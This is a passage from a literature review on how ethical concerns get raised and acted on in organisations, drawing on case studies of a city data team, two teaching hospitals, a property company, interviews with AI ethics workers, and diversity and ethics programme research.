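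The two laboratories differ in ways that make Shilton's result look easier to achieve than it is. Phones that record their owners' lives make privacy hard to ignore. Shilton also took part in the work, and she notes in *Technology Development with an Agenda* (2010) that research on values in design increasingly includes deliberate intervention. Having such a researcher present may explain part of the result, and a company would have to hire one.

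### A city team under good conditions

The team that Rattay and colleagues studied had a great deal of support. It belonged to the innovation department of a major European city, a public body that does not need its prototypes to make a profit. Five years earlier, the city had adopted a manifesto on responsible data, developed with citizens and businesses. It then employed its own ethics experts and designers, who built a toolkit to fit the way its technical teams worked. Rattay met two of these teams, and the paper concentrates on the one that kept using the toolkit.

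The toolkit centres on a workshop around a tablecloth-sized poster. The team writes down what its project is for and whom it serves, connects the project to the values in the manifesto, scores itself on each value and lists the risks that follow from low scores. It then chooses remedies and writes them on a strip that members can cut off and hang by their desks. After one session with an expert, the team runs later sessions by itself. One member becomes the Ethics Owner and makes sure these sessions happen.

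Rattay worked with the teams in person for five weeks in 2023, mostly on a route planner for people with limited mobility, and joined meetings online before and after. She conducted 13 interviews and sat in on 45 meetings. As the toolkit's designers had hoped, the team repeated the workshop for new projects and changed its plans as a result. But its members were anxious and frustrated, and kept asking her what they were doing wrong.

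Rattay and colleagues recognised this as moral stress, a concept from management research that nursing scholars study as moral distress. It is anxiety about whether one can meet one's moral obligations. A person can feel it when the right action is clear but impossible, or when two right actions conflict. In nursing, common causes are heavy workloads, time pressure and unclear roles. Nurses who get no relief may start avoiding morally difficult situations or leave the job.

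Within the team, the stress fell mainly on the Ethics Owner, a data scientist whom the researchers call Nadine. Her colleagues planned their work in three-week periods and chose tasks from a shared list, so ideas not on the list would not get done. Nadine turned the workshop's sticky notes into entries on the list, which took moral judgement. For example, when the team decided to plan for a second kind of user with more complicated needs, she added on her own initiative that a designer must take part, because she worried that somebody would forget. She disliked her title, which she said "feels heavy". Her colleagues helped by reviewing one another's work and kindly pointing out when something was unfinished.

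Relations with the rest of the city administration were harder. Before the toolkit, the division of labour was fairly clear. Lawyers judged whether a project complied with the rules, and the technical team judged whether it would work. The workshops taught the team to notice problems that neither check covered, such as a project that met every regulation but still seemed a bad idea. Meanwhile ChatGPT had come out, and other departments wanted AI. Senior managers asked for an internal version, and the team kept asking who it was for and why the city needed it. Team members now felt responsible for deciding which doubts to raise, but they had no authority to act on them. The project manager said a manager would eventually have to sign off on "a sort of political choice".

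The team also worried about how its products would affect the city. It had built a computer-vision model to measure how much of each pavement was free for wheelchairs, then realised that the model could also find badly parked bicycles and large flowerpots. Officials could use it to issue fines without making the pavements any easier to use, and the team tried to make sure that others recognised this risk. Another worry was that if the team's route planner guided wheelchair users round obstacles, other departments might feel less pressure to remove them. The team decided to share its data on obstacles with officials, but it did not have the power to rebuild the streets.

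Inside the team, people could share their doubts and turn some of them into tasks. The city had no similar way to handle the other two kinds of worry. It had procedures for legal questions and formal political decisions, but none for a technical team's unease about a lawful project. Only the technical teams had received the training, so they had become more sensitive to ethical problems while the managers above them still wanted quick results. Rattay and colleagues recommend debriefing sessions, permission to admit feeling inadequate, and commitment from the top of the organisation.

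The last of these seems to matter most. Much of the team's distress came from having responsibility without authority, which a debriefing session does not give them. The session could even make a bad arrangement easier to live with, as the team feared its own app might. An organisation that wants people to raise doubts about projects could instead name a manager who must respond within, say, two weeks.

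The researchers also suggest that moral stress could explain why so many ethics efforts in technology fail. Their case does not test this, because the team carried on despite the stress. They did not measure stress before or after the toolkit arrived, and settled on the concept while analysing their notes. But they rightly call the city a best case. If a kind, committed team in a supportive public body found the work this uncomfortable, a team with a sales target will probably find it worse. Most workshop evaluations would miss the problem, because they record how people feel on the day.

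### Two hospitals and one rule

Surgical trainees in the United States, called residents, used to work 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003 a national rule limited them to 80, for the sake of patients' safety and residents' lives. Hospitals that broke the rule could lose their accreditation for training surgeons. Kellogg followed two teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, from three months before they introduced new arrangements in 2002 until a year afterwards. They had similar numbers of surgeons and residents and adopted similar plans. Each put three extra residents on the night shift so that first-year residents, known as interns, could work from six in the morning until seven in the evening instead of from four until nine.

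To leave on time, an intern had to hand over unfinished routine work, such as the paperwork for new patients, to a night resident who was usually more senior. Under surgical custom, juniors could not ask for this kind of help. Surgeons also admired colleagues who trusted nobody else with a patient and were the last to go home.

Many senior residents and staff surgeons at both hospitals resisted. They gossiped about interns who tried to hand work over, gave interesting operations to those who stayed late, and taught the others less. When an intern did pass on a task, the night resident might pretend to forget it, and the chief resident, the most senior on the team, would blame the intern, so the interns soon stopped trying to hand work over.

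Besides the interns and the directors of surgery, 12 more senior residents at Advent and 11 at Bayshore supported the change. At both hospitals the reformers ate together, complained about the old guard and built up their courage. After about five months they persuaded the directors to repeat that night residents must accept the work. The interns tried again, but night residents kept dropping tasks, which disrupted operations and caused lapses in patient care. Bayshore's reformers then gave up, while Advent's kept going. After ten and a half months Advent's staff surgeons agreed to replace the most resistant group of night residents with an intern, and the opposition faded.

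Kellogg tracked 101 handovers. In those before the new arrangements, interns never passed on routine work. Once practice had settled, interns at Advent passed it on in 91% of 35 handovers, while interns at Bayshore did so in none of 30.

She traces the difference to a daily meeting. At Advent, each surgical team, from the intern to the chief resident, met in a private room in the late afternoon, and the night resident usually joined for part of the time. The staffing rota changed about once a month, and in some months a team happened to consist entirely of reformers. Those teams could work out the new division of labour in detail. They agreed, for example, that the night resident would write the patients' notes, and that on busy nights the intern could finish them later in the day. The intern heard the chief approve this in front of everyone and no longer felt that he was asking for a favour.

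At Bayshore the equivalent meeting took place in a lounge where other residents were using the computers. The chief or another senior was often absent, and those present discussed only the patients. On one team of reformers, an intern and a night resident misunderstood each other and a blood test was missed. Everyone saw this as proof that things get lost in handovers. At Advent, similar mix-ups led the team to change its procedure.

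Kellogg calls the Advent meetings "relational spaces", where people who defend the old system are absent, there is time to talk about more than the task, and everyone whose job must change is present. Lunches met only the first two conditions. Bayshore's reformers were no less defiant over lunch than Advent's, and spoke of "us" and "them" in 83% of the informal conversations that Kellogg recorded in detail, compared with 77% at Advent. Reformers at neither hospital negotiated a joint solution over lunch, but Advent's reformer-only teams did so in 55% of their afternoon meetings.

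Widder and colleagues hoped that an ethics game would help employees find allies, but Kellogg's hospital study suggests that this may not be enough. Four worried engineers from different teams are like the reformers in the Bayshore cafeteria. In the pharmacy case, the engineer would do better in a room with the product manager, the person who buys the recordings and someone from sales, provided that all three were sympathetic. Kellogg's finding also helps reconcile the need for authority in the room with the need to be away from superiors. Advent's interns spoke freely in front of chiefs who also wanted the reform, because they needed to get away from its opponents, who were not always their bosses.

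Two hospitals are too few to settle why the outcomes differed. Advent's residency programme was more prestigious, and Kellogg acknowledges that its reformers may have been more skilful or better connected in ways she could not see. However, Advent's reformers attempted the change in teams made up of reformers but not in mixed teams, so the hospital's culture or status cannot be the whole explanation. The rota assigned people at random before the reform began, so the reformers had not arranged the meetings themselves. Kellogg's later book, *Challenging Operations*, covers a third hospital, and the reform failed in two of the three.

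The hospital reformers also had advantages that an engineer with an ethical concern usually lacks. The rule set a numerical limit, breaking it threatened the hospital's accreditation, and interns who won could go home earlier. An engineer who argues for older callers gains nothing personally and may lose a promotion. If a third or so of reforms succeed under the hospitals' conditions, ethical concerns raised in companies probably succeed less often.

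### Principles in a property company

Baljević and colleagues describe a construction and property company with about 11,000 employees that has traditionally judged itself on its social and environmental record as well as its profits. The company set up a digital unit in 2018 and hired Baljević the following year to build its data science. Her role introduced the "responsible use of data", which meant being open and accountable about data beyond what the law required. For 18 months she took notes on the development of one data-driven product, and conducted 19 interviews with people who worked on it.

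On paper, the company had done much of what advocates of responsible AI recommend. It had principles for reviewing the product, but the reviewers never applied them. It also had some educational material, and an ethics item in the checks that staff had to complete before a customer started using the product. Most of the people Baljević interviewed did not know that this item existed. When she asked who was responsible for it, they named nine kinds of role, and the people in those roles seemed equally unaware.

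An hour's interview with a senior manager would probably have covered the principles and the check, but Baljević saw why they had no effect. Nobody argued against using data responsibly, but the subject never became urgent. The company reorganised three times in 18 months, and product managers promised features to show progress. Several people in the data team cared about ethics, but the reporting structure kept them away from decisions. Staff understood that revenue came first. One participant said of delays caused by senior managers, "I will lose my job over this", and people who are frightened or exhausted are unlikely to raise an extra concern.

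The only thing staff could remember changing the company's conduct was a large customer's threat to stop working with it, which led managers to begin a whole programme of change. A smaller customer championed the ethical use of data, but this had no lasting effect. This fits Selznick's theory of co-optation, which predicts that organisations make concessions to those who can damage them.

The evidence about the large customer comes from what staff told Baljević about earlier events, and the paper does not specify what the customer wanted. Baljević was also studying the neglect of an initiative she had joined the company to lead, and disappointment may have made her quicker to notice neglect than modest success. To reduce this risk, her two co-authors analysed the material separately, although neither had been at the company. Even so, these weaknesses do not easily account for the forgotten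 check, because the people who should have been using it had never heard of it.

### The attempts compared

The city, the two hospitals and the property company all tried to change how people worked. The table compares them with the conditions that organisational sociology suggests.

| Condition | City team | Advent | Bayshore | Property company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | Over its own tasks, not over which projects the city wanted | Directors and some chief residents backed the reform | As at Advent | No clear owner |
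| Space away from opponents | The team's own workshops | Private team meetings, in some months | Lunch tables, without the whole team | None reported |
| Allies across ranks | Ethics experts, but few managers | Interns to chiefs, in the same team | Interns to chiefs, but seldom together | Some colleagues in the data team |
| Outside pressure | Mainly towards adopting AI | Possible loss of accreditation | Possible loss of accreditation | One large customer |
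| Tie to routine work | Entries in the team's task list | Daily handover | Daily handover, on paper only | A check that few knew about |
| Later check on results | The team's regular reviews | Daily discussion of what had gone wrong | Interns took the blame | None reported |
| Change in daily work | Within the team's own tasks | Yes | No | Only when the large customer insisted |

The two hospitals had the same outside pressure and equally supportive directors, so neither factor is sufficient. But the property company's case suggests that without pressure a company may never reach the quarrel that the hospitals had. A customer or regulator can force an organisation to take up a question, but the people who do the work must then agree on who will do what differently, which Advent's teams had time to do every afternoon.

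The city team shows what people can achieve with little authority when ethical discussion is closely tied to their routine work. It reached the third of the five steps, a changed decision, when the decision was its own. It also changed its routine by holding a workshop for each new project. Nobody outside the team had to change anything, and management still decided whether the city needed its own chatbot.

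None of these researchers studied whether the changes helped the people they were meant to help. Kellogg counted handovers but did not measure whether patients became safer. The city team built prototypes, and Rattay left before anyone could tell whether the route planner helped wheelchair users or let the city put off repairing its pavements. Observers would need to stay for years, or return later, to see such effects.

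Access also affects which organisations appear in this literature. The city welcomed Rattay and was enthusiastic about her findings, and both hospitals let Kellogg watch them struggle. Many company teams refused to let Widder and colleagues study even a card game. The least flattering account comes from the property company, where the researcher already worked. Companies that would look as bad have good reason to keep outside observers away, so the published cases probably make ethics work look more successful than it usually is.

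## Interviews and surveys of people who do ethics work in technology companies

Researchers have observed work inside only a handful of organisations, but interviewers can talk to people from dozens, including some who have left and no longer depend on their manager's goodwill. Interviews are most useful for learning what happens after someone notices a problem, including whom they told, if anyone, and what came of it. However, the account nearly always comes from the person who had the concern.

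### Engineers who know and say nothing

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) disputes the assumption, usually made in codes of ethics and audit requirements, that engineers who build harmful systems lack knowledge or good values. The researchers interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They analysed the interviews with grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Every participant fitted the category "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers could name harms, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put into practice. One participant thought all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised".

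Vlasceanu and colleagues give five reasons. Engineers who work deep inside a system are far from its users. Tools and checkboxes replace judgement, and managers reward speed over rigour. Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years. Companies also ask engineers for ethical judgements they have no training to make. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), which announced the research, describes the result as "compliance theatre", in which organisations signal ethical commitment without consistently acting on it.

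Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concludes that training individual engineers more intensively will make no difference. That seems inconsistent with the fifth reason, since people who lack the training for a judgement might benefit from some. She and her colleagues recommend interdisciplinary teams, so they would presumably rather put a specialist on the team.

The Manchester interviews are harder to reconcile with the observations of Nahar and colleagues, who found that most data scientists they observed thought responsible AI had little to do with their work. The interview format may partly explain the difference. People who agree to a long conversation about AI ethics have probably thought about the subject already, and the interviewer's questions direct their attention to it in a way that their everyday work does not. The interviews are therefore good evidence that engineers recognise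 risks when asked, but much weaker evidence that they notice them unprompted.

Other practitioners recognise a risk but do not regard it as an ethical matter or as their responsibility. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). To the researchers' initial surprise, many answered ethical questions by referring to the law, company policy or business practice. Some treated AI tools as neutral instruments and placed the ethical responsibility on the user. Engineers who think this way see no ethical concern to raise. It is not known how many engineers resemble the Manchester participants, and the Manchester team plans a larger survey to test its findings.

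According to several sources, people who have concerns find it difficult to raise them. In a survey of 115 software practitioners and interviews with 21, across five continents, concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the practitioners' industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what practitioners could do about their concerns. Even engineers with a fair amount of power often could not resolve them.

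*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The figure includes people who had done so only once, and it covers concerns about accuracy and about what a system could do as well as safety. Movchan published the results on its own blog, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

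When asked why they had stayed silent, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity, the company shares that staff often earn by staying. An engineer who would lose a year's worth of shares by resigning has little of the leverage that Hirschman saw in a threat to leave, even if her skills are scarce.

### "Whose job is this?"

When somebody raises an ethical concern, someone has to be responsible for dealing with it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. They recruited people through referrals and chose those whose work directly affected AI products, excluding those who only did research. Fourteen interviewees worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered time for it outside their official job. One said that people who brought up unfair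 algorithms faced the question "Whose job is this?"

The volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews, and some risked promotion to do it. In several cases, however, a company set up a full-time team after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. This is a rare example of individual initiative reaching the last of the five steps, a changed routine. But Rakova and colleagues recruited people who were still doing the work, so the study would mostly miss volunteers who had investigated a model, got nowhere and given up.

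Most interviewees said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Some had learned to use the threat of this pressure, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. One sent screenshots of a system's bad outputs to influential colleagues. As Selznick's theory would suggest, these employees were invoking somebody who could damage the organisation. In the invented pharmacy case, the engineer might ask her manager to imagine a local newspaper story about an 80-year-old man who could not order his heart pills.

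Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, since each can plausibly say that someone else is responsible. *Excuses, Excuses* draws on existing studies of AI developers to argue that they do feel responsible for more than their role requires, but lack a community to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. A workshop could provide such a community for a day, but developers would need one whenever a choice came up.

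In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd examined "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics work in technology companies. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the paper found that this work conflicts with three ways of thinking common in these companies: technological solutionism (problems have technical fixes), meritocracy (talented people can be trusted to judge for themselves) and market fundamentalism (the market decides what is worth building). Appointing an ethics owner does not resolve these conflicts, because an owner who works within these beliefs will tend to look for a software tool, leave the judgement to the engineers and drop whatever reduces revenue. The argument is about ideology and does not establish what happens in a particular meeting with a product team.

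### Asking a product team for time and money

In 2022, Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics and interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former ethics workers, employees whose job is to bring ethical concerns into product work.

Engineers and product managers were usually friendly to ethics workers, but trouble began when ethics workers asked for resources. One interviewee said a team might need money to collect a new dataset or relabel an old one, and people with time to run a fairness test. Product managers controlled these resources and were responsible for the launch date, so ethics workers tried to persuade them to pay out of the project's budget. Teams also tended to ask for advice late, after they had trained the model. Interviewees who had been involved while a product was still an idea said their suggestions could shape its direction.

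People who audit algorithms report similar frustration. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, in which 80% of auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. Few auditors can expect every recommendation to be accepted, so the figure does not measure how often recommendations are rejected. It does show that formal expert advice often fails to lead to the third step, a changed decision.

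Some ethics workers learned to avoid the word "ethics" itself. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and instead offered to help it make a better product. This is sensible, and it agrees with what one player of Widder and colleagues' card game said about ethical problems that grow into product questions. But several interviewees described cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature altogether, which is awkward to present as a product improvement to a team whose job is to build the AI.

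Companies steer by what they call North Star metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and anyone who wanted to slow a product down had to argue in those terms. James worked as an intern at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to find evidence concrete enough to convince the company that it would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it. He did not see anyone find such evidence while he was there. The company also reorganised so often that he had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what others had already tried.

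The other difficulty was that there was no agreed target score for fairness. Engineers who received fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. An engineer who doesn't know when she has finished will find it hard to get time for the work, though critics might take the question as a sign of a tick-box mentality.

Results varied from team to team because so much depended on personal relations. Ethics workers focused on teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others. This is understandable when time is limited, but it means that help goes disproportionately to the teams that need it least. The same selection effect complicates the evidence from Google's volunteers.

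Ethics work was personally hard on some interviewees. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company and then left. He realised that if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He thought such decisions often fell to people too junior to make them. Interviewees from marginalised backgrounds felt the pressure more sharply. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most committed to the work had often faced discrimination, which made them more likely to speak up and more exposed when they did. Rakova and colleagues also heard about stress, and some of their interviewees left their organisations within about a year of the interview.

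### Something to point to

A written tool can make raising a concern less personal. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions about a project's data, the people it affects, its likely impact and possible remedies. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, publishes the Canvas and recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. One user said that when colleagues ask why the team is questioning things, "we can point them to" the Canvas to show that nobody is making it up. Another said the institute's name reassured small firms and start-ups.

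This benefit is modest but real. With such a page, the pharmacy engineer would be answering a question that everyone on the project had to answer, and would no longer seem to accuse whoever bought the recordings. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had mixed views on checklists for a similar reason. They did not expect a checklist to correct anything by itself, but they thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the product team.

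People who ran workshops with the Canvas often did not know whether anyone had acted on the conclusions, and none of the users had formally evaluated its effect. Several thought that a session of one to three hours was too short to decide what to do next. One said that the Canvas identifies a risk but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Issues tended to be dropped unless an expert or a committed insider pursued them.

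Two users said the Canvas had stopped a project, and five said it had allowed one to go ahead because the team saw that it could deal with its concerns. It is impossible to tell whether those five projects became safer or their teams only became more comfortable, because Worth and colleagues did not ask for details of specific projects, which organisations are reluctant to share.

One user's organisation adapted the Canvas so that a product manager could check how people had worked through the questions. Another user ran a workshop to show senior staff what the questions could add, and the organisation then made a range of ethics activities compulsory, with strict requirements to act on any concerns that came up. In both cases, somebody with authority saw the tool and made follow-up part of the job.

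Seven of the 22 users worked for the Open Data Institute, where two of the three researchers have part-time jobs, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. Worth and colleagues acknowledge this and note that most participants championed the tool within their organisations. This makes the doubts about follow-up more believable, since enthusiasts had reason to report success.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required impact assessments at the start of product development. If the assessment marked a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to approve it. Most of those who described such a process liked it. Many of the others envied their colleagues in privacy and security, whose checks were already routine.

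They also wanted regulation, partly because fines would get executives' attention and partly because a legal standard would settle arguments over what counts as fair. Edelman's work on employment law suggests a danger, since employers responded to a vague law by creating visible offices and rules. Research on corporate privacy by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, which Rakova and colleagues discuss, presents vagueness more favourably. Because nobody was sure what regulators would demand, companies relied on the judgement of their own privacy professionals, who gained autonomy and power.

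The same law can lead to either outcome, probably depending largely on whether the company gives the vague clause to a specialist whom the board listens to or to whoever maintains the templates. The Manchester researchers want regulators to look beyond the documents and check whether companies follow their safeguards, which would make the templates less useful as a defence.

### The people nobody interviewed

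Interview studies of ethics work rarely include the managers who turned down proposals. Such a manager may remember a weak proposal, while the person who made it may blame the company. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or their employer's legal advice.

Their one conversation with a director, whom they call Siva, is therefore very useful. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and had never seen an ethical problem around a launch, and explained that the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. One interview is weak evidence, but Siva's answers suggest that a manager can fail to act on concerns without feeling that he has rejected any.

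Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The ethics workers had found product teams friendly, but they could meet only the teams that knew about them. If these six managers are at all typical, many ethical concerns never reach the person who makes the decision.

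Some evidence also comes from managers. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of AI decision-makers surveyed by the consultancy EY in the United States knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY sells advice on governance and gains from the impression that companies need it. But managers have little reason to admit such a thing, so their answers give the ethics workers' account support that more interviews with ethics workers could not. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which relies on documents from four organisations, including Google, reaches a compatible conclusion. All four had publicly committed to ethical AI and none rejected oversight outright, but oversight lost its authority as competition pressed them to move faster.

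Little of this research covers the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In January, OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. How well such a policy works depends on how many people use it and what happens to their concerns. AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing in AI, is surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has promised a report. The report will not rank the companies, so respondents cannot help or hurt their employer by distorting their answers, but the most frightened employees may still not reply.

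The interviews by Rakova's and Ali's teams are also dated, because the occupation has changed since then. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible-tech workforce. Positions such as AI ethicist, algorithmic auditor and diversity specialist fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while compliance and regulation jobs came to dominate. The share could have fallen because other jobs were added, so the figures don't show that most ethicists lost their jobs. But a concern is now more likely to go to someone who checks whether the product breaks a rule, and the city team that Rattay observed worried most about projects that broke no rules.

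### When an agent writes the code

Most of these interviews also predate the widespread use of coding agents, programs that write and change software on instruction. Nobody yet knows how these agents affect the first two steps, noticing and speaking up. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists it as an open question whether developers who rely on them become less likely to recognise ethical problems or less willing to deal with them. It also leaves open whether phrases such as "the agent decided" shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that sell and deploy the agent. If they do, agents worsen the problem of many hands by adding something else that is easy to blame.

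Developers often give an AI agent standing instructions in a file that it reads before each task. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined such files in open-source projects. The ethical instructions were mostly about developers and maintainers, such as a requirement that the agent get approval before committing a change. Few concerned end users or society, although some files called for text descriptions of images, which help blind people. Projects also disagreed about honesty, with some telling the agent to disclose its part in the work and one demanding that "nothing carries AI attribution".

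An instruction file could nevertheless give an individual engineer unusual influence over a routine. A rule in it applies to every later task, whoever is on the project, and a developer may be able to add one without asking for a budget. The pharmacy engineer could tell the agent to report the speakers' ages before training on any set of recordings. The agent might not always comply, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* calls for benchmarks of how reliably agents follow ethical instructions. She would also need to think of older callers before she could write the rule.

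## Comparisons of ethics and diversity programmes across many firms

Responsible-AI programmes are too new for there to be studies following hundreds of them over decades. American employers began running programmes against workplace discrimination in the 1960s, and sociologists have used government records to see how the workforce changed afterwards. Surveys of corporate ethics programmes, which mostly deal with employee misconduct, go back to the 1990s. This evidence bears on AI ethics only by analogy, but it covers many organisations, and the best of it measures results without asking participants how the programme went.

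### Seven diversity programmes in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, asked which common diversity programmes led to more women and black people in management. They used the reports for 1971 to 2002 in which larger private employers were required by federal law to give the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff each year, in nine broad job categories. Interviewers also asked a personnel manager at each workplace when it had started or dropped each programme. The resulting data contained 16,265 yearly records from 708 workplaces.

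Two of the seven programmes, diversity training and appraising managers on diversity, aim to reduce bias in individual managers. Networking and mentoring aim to make women and minority staff less isolated. The other three make somebody responsible for progress: full-time diversity staff, committees drawn from different departments and ranks, and affirmative action plans, in which an employer reviews its workforce each year, sets goals and puts a member of staff in charge of them.

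Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for the general trend. They did this because firms with and without a committee can differ in many other ways; for example, one may be a retailer and the other a chemical plant. Suppose women held 10% of management jobs in a factory before it set up a committee and 17% afterwards, while their share in workplaces without a committee rose from 20% to 24%. The factory gained seven points and the others four, so the committee's estimated effect is roughly three points. This method, called a fixed-effects model, controls for the factory's lower starting point and anything else about it that stays the same, even if nobody measured it. The researchers also adjusted for things that change, such as a workplace's size, its lawsuits, the diversity of its top managers and the local labour force.

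They reported results as odds. If white women hold 20 of every 100 management jobs, the odds are 20 to 80, and a 19% rise in the odds raises their share to about 23 in 100. The table shows how the odds for each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme. A dash means no statistically clear change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
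| Appraising managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |

Only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups, and both were fairly rare. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered training, while 19% had a committee and 11% had diversity staff. The gains were also small in absolute terms, since even the 27% rise for black women took them only from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%.

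Training worked better when somebody was responsible for the result. White women gained more from training in workplaces with a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Among firms with federal government contracts, training preceded gains for white women and black men, while in other firms it preceded losses for white and black women. Kalev and colleagues think the contractors did better because the government expected them to put someone in charge. Even where a person or body was responsible, training never produced gains as consistent as those that followed committees.

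A diversity committee is itself a form of discussion, so these results do not compare discussion with action. Its members come from different departments, as the members of a good ethics workshop might, but they keep meeting and track a number. The researchers did not observe any committees, so they can only guess why committees succeed. They suggest that a committee leads people across the firm to take responsibility for the goal. That would fit the study of Britain's health service, where wide contacts helped with the more radical changes.

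### Compulsory and voluntary training

In *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity*, Kalev and Dobbin (2020) used data from 805 workplaces over the same period to investigate why training does so badly. About four-fifths of the firms that trained their managers made attendance compulsory. Compulsory training preceded lower odds for black women and Asian-American women and had no clear effect on the other underrepresented groups. Voluntary training preceded higher odds for black men, Hispanic men, and Asian-American men and women.

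*Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016), which Dobbin and Kalev wrote for managers in Harvard Business Review, reports that five years after a company began to require diversity training, the share of black women among its managers had fallen by 9% on average. Voluntary training led to increases of 9% to 13% for groups such as black and Hispanic men. These changes are relative to small starting shares. If black women held 2% of management jobs, a 9% fall would leave them with about 1.8%.

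Kalev and Dobbin argue that people resist pressure to change how they think and more readily adopt a goal they feel they chose. They cite Alvin Gouldner's study of a gypsum company in the 1950s, where new rules against absenteeism sharply increased it. The results for different kinds of training content also support this explanation. Compulsory courses about working with people from different cultures preceded gains for several groups, while compulsory courses that covered the law preceded only losses for them. But nobody asked the managers how they felt about the training, so the explanation remains an inference. The result for voluntary training also rests on only about 50 workplaces, compared with 207 that required attendance.

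Using data up to 2015, Kalev and Dobbin (2024), in *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, again found that training about legal compliance preceded falls in the share of managers from several groups, including 12% for white women and 14% for black women. They describe a California hospital where managers must correctly answer nine questions at the end of an online course. The personnel department keeps the results to show that it explained the rules if anyone complains about a manager. This is symbolic compliance, and a course with that purpose can succeed without affecting promotions. Kalev and Dobbin also found that even legal training strengthened the effects of committees and diversity managers when firms introduced them together. Mentoring looked better than it had in 2006, with gains of 7% to 17% for black women and for Hispanic and Asian-American men and women.

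Making ethics workshops voluntary would leave out people who see no problem with their work, including some whom Stanford's compulsory ethics review reached. That review requires a project team to answer an ethical question before it receives funding, whereas a compulsory diversity course requires managers to sit through instruction about their own attitudes. In the invented pharmacy case, the company could require teams to report every voice product's error rate for callers over 70 while keeping workshops voluntary for engineers.

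Safety training is a closer comparison for AI ethics, because it aims to prevent physical harm. According to Kalev and Dobbin, a survey of 80 safety training programmes found that 25 changed behaviour and 17 reduced injuries. The successful programmes were taught live, in small groups, over several sessions, and had people practise the new routine. Most ethics workshops are live and in small groups, but a one-day workshop cannot be spread over several sessions and rarely gives the team a new routine to practise.

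### What firms put in an ethics programme

Kaptein (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs*, compared how often people observed unethical behaviour in organisations with and without ethics programmes. They observed it less often in organisations with a programme, and less often still in those that had adopted more of the nine components studied. Pre-employment screening was the only component that showed no relationship with unethical behaviour.

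Kaptein also worked out the best order for adopting the other components. It starts with a code of ethics, followed by training and communication, accountability policies, monitoring and auditing, and policies for investigating and correcting misconduct. All five are directly related to less unethical behaviour. An ethics officer or office, a line for reporting concerns, and incentive policies come later and are only indirectly related to it. *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs* reports that American organisations already adopt the components in nearly this order.

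That agreement makes the result harder to interpret. If most firms begin with a code and training, the ones with an ethics officer will usually be those with the oldest programmes, so it is difficult to separate the officer's effect from that of the programme's age. The measure also has problems. Training may teach people to recognise misconduct they used to overlook, which would make a good programme look worse, just as better-led hospital units recorded more medication errors. Staff who like their employer may also both notice its ethics programme and overlook the firm's faults.

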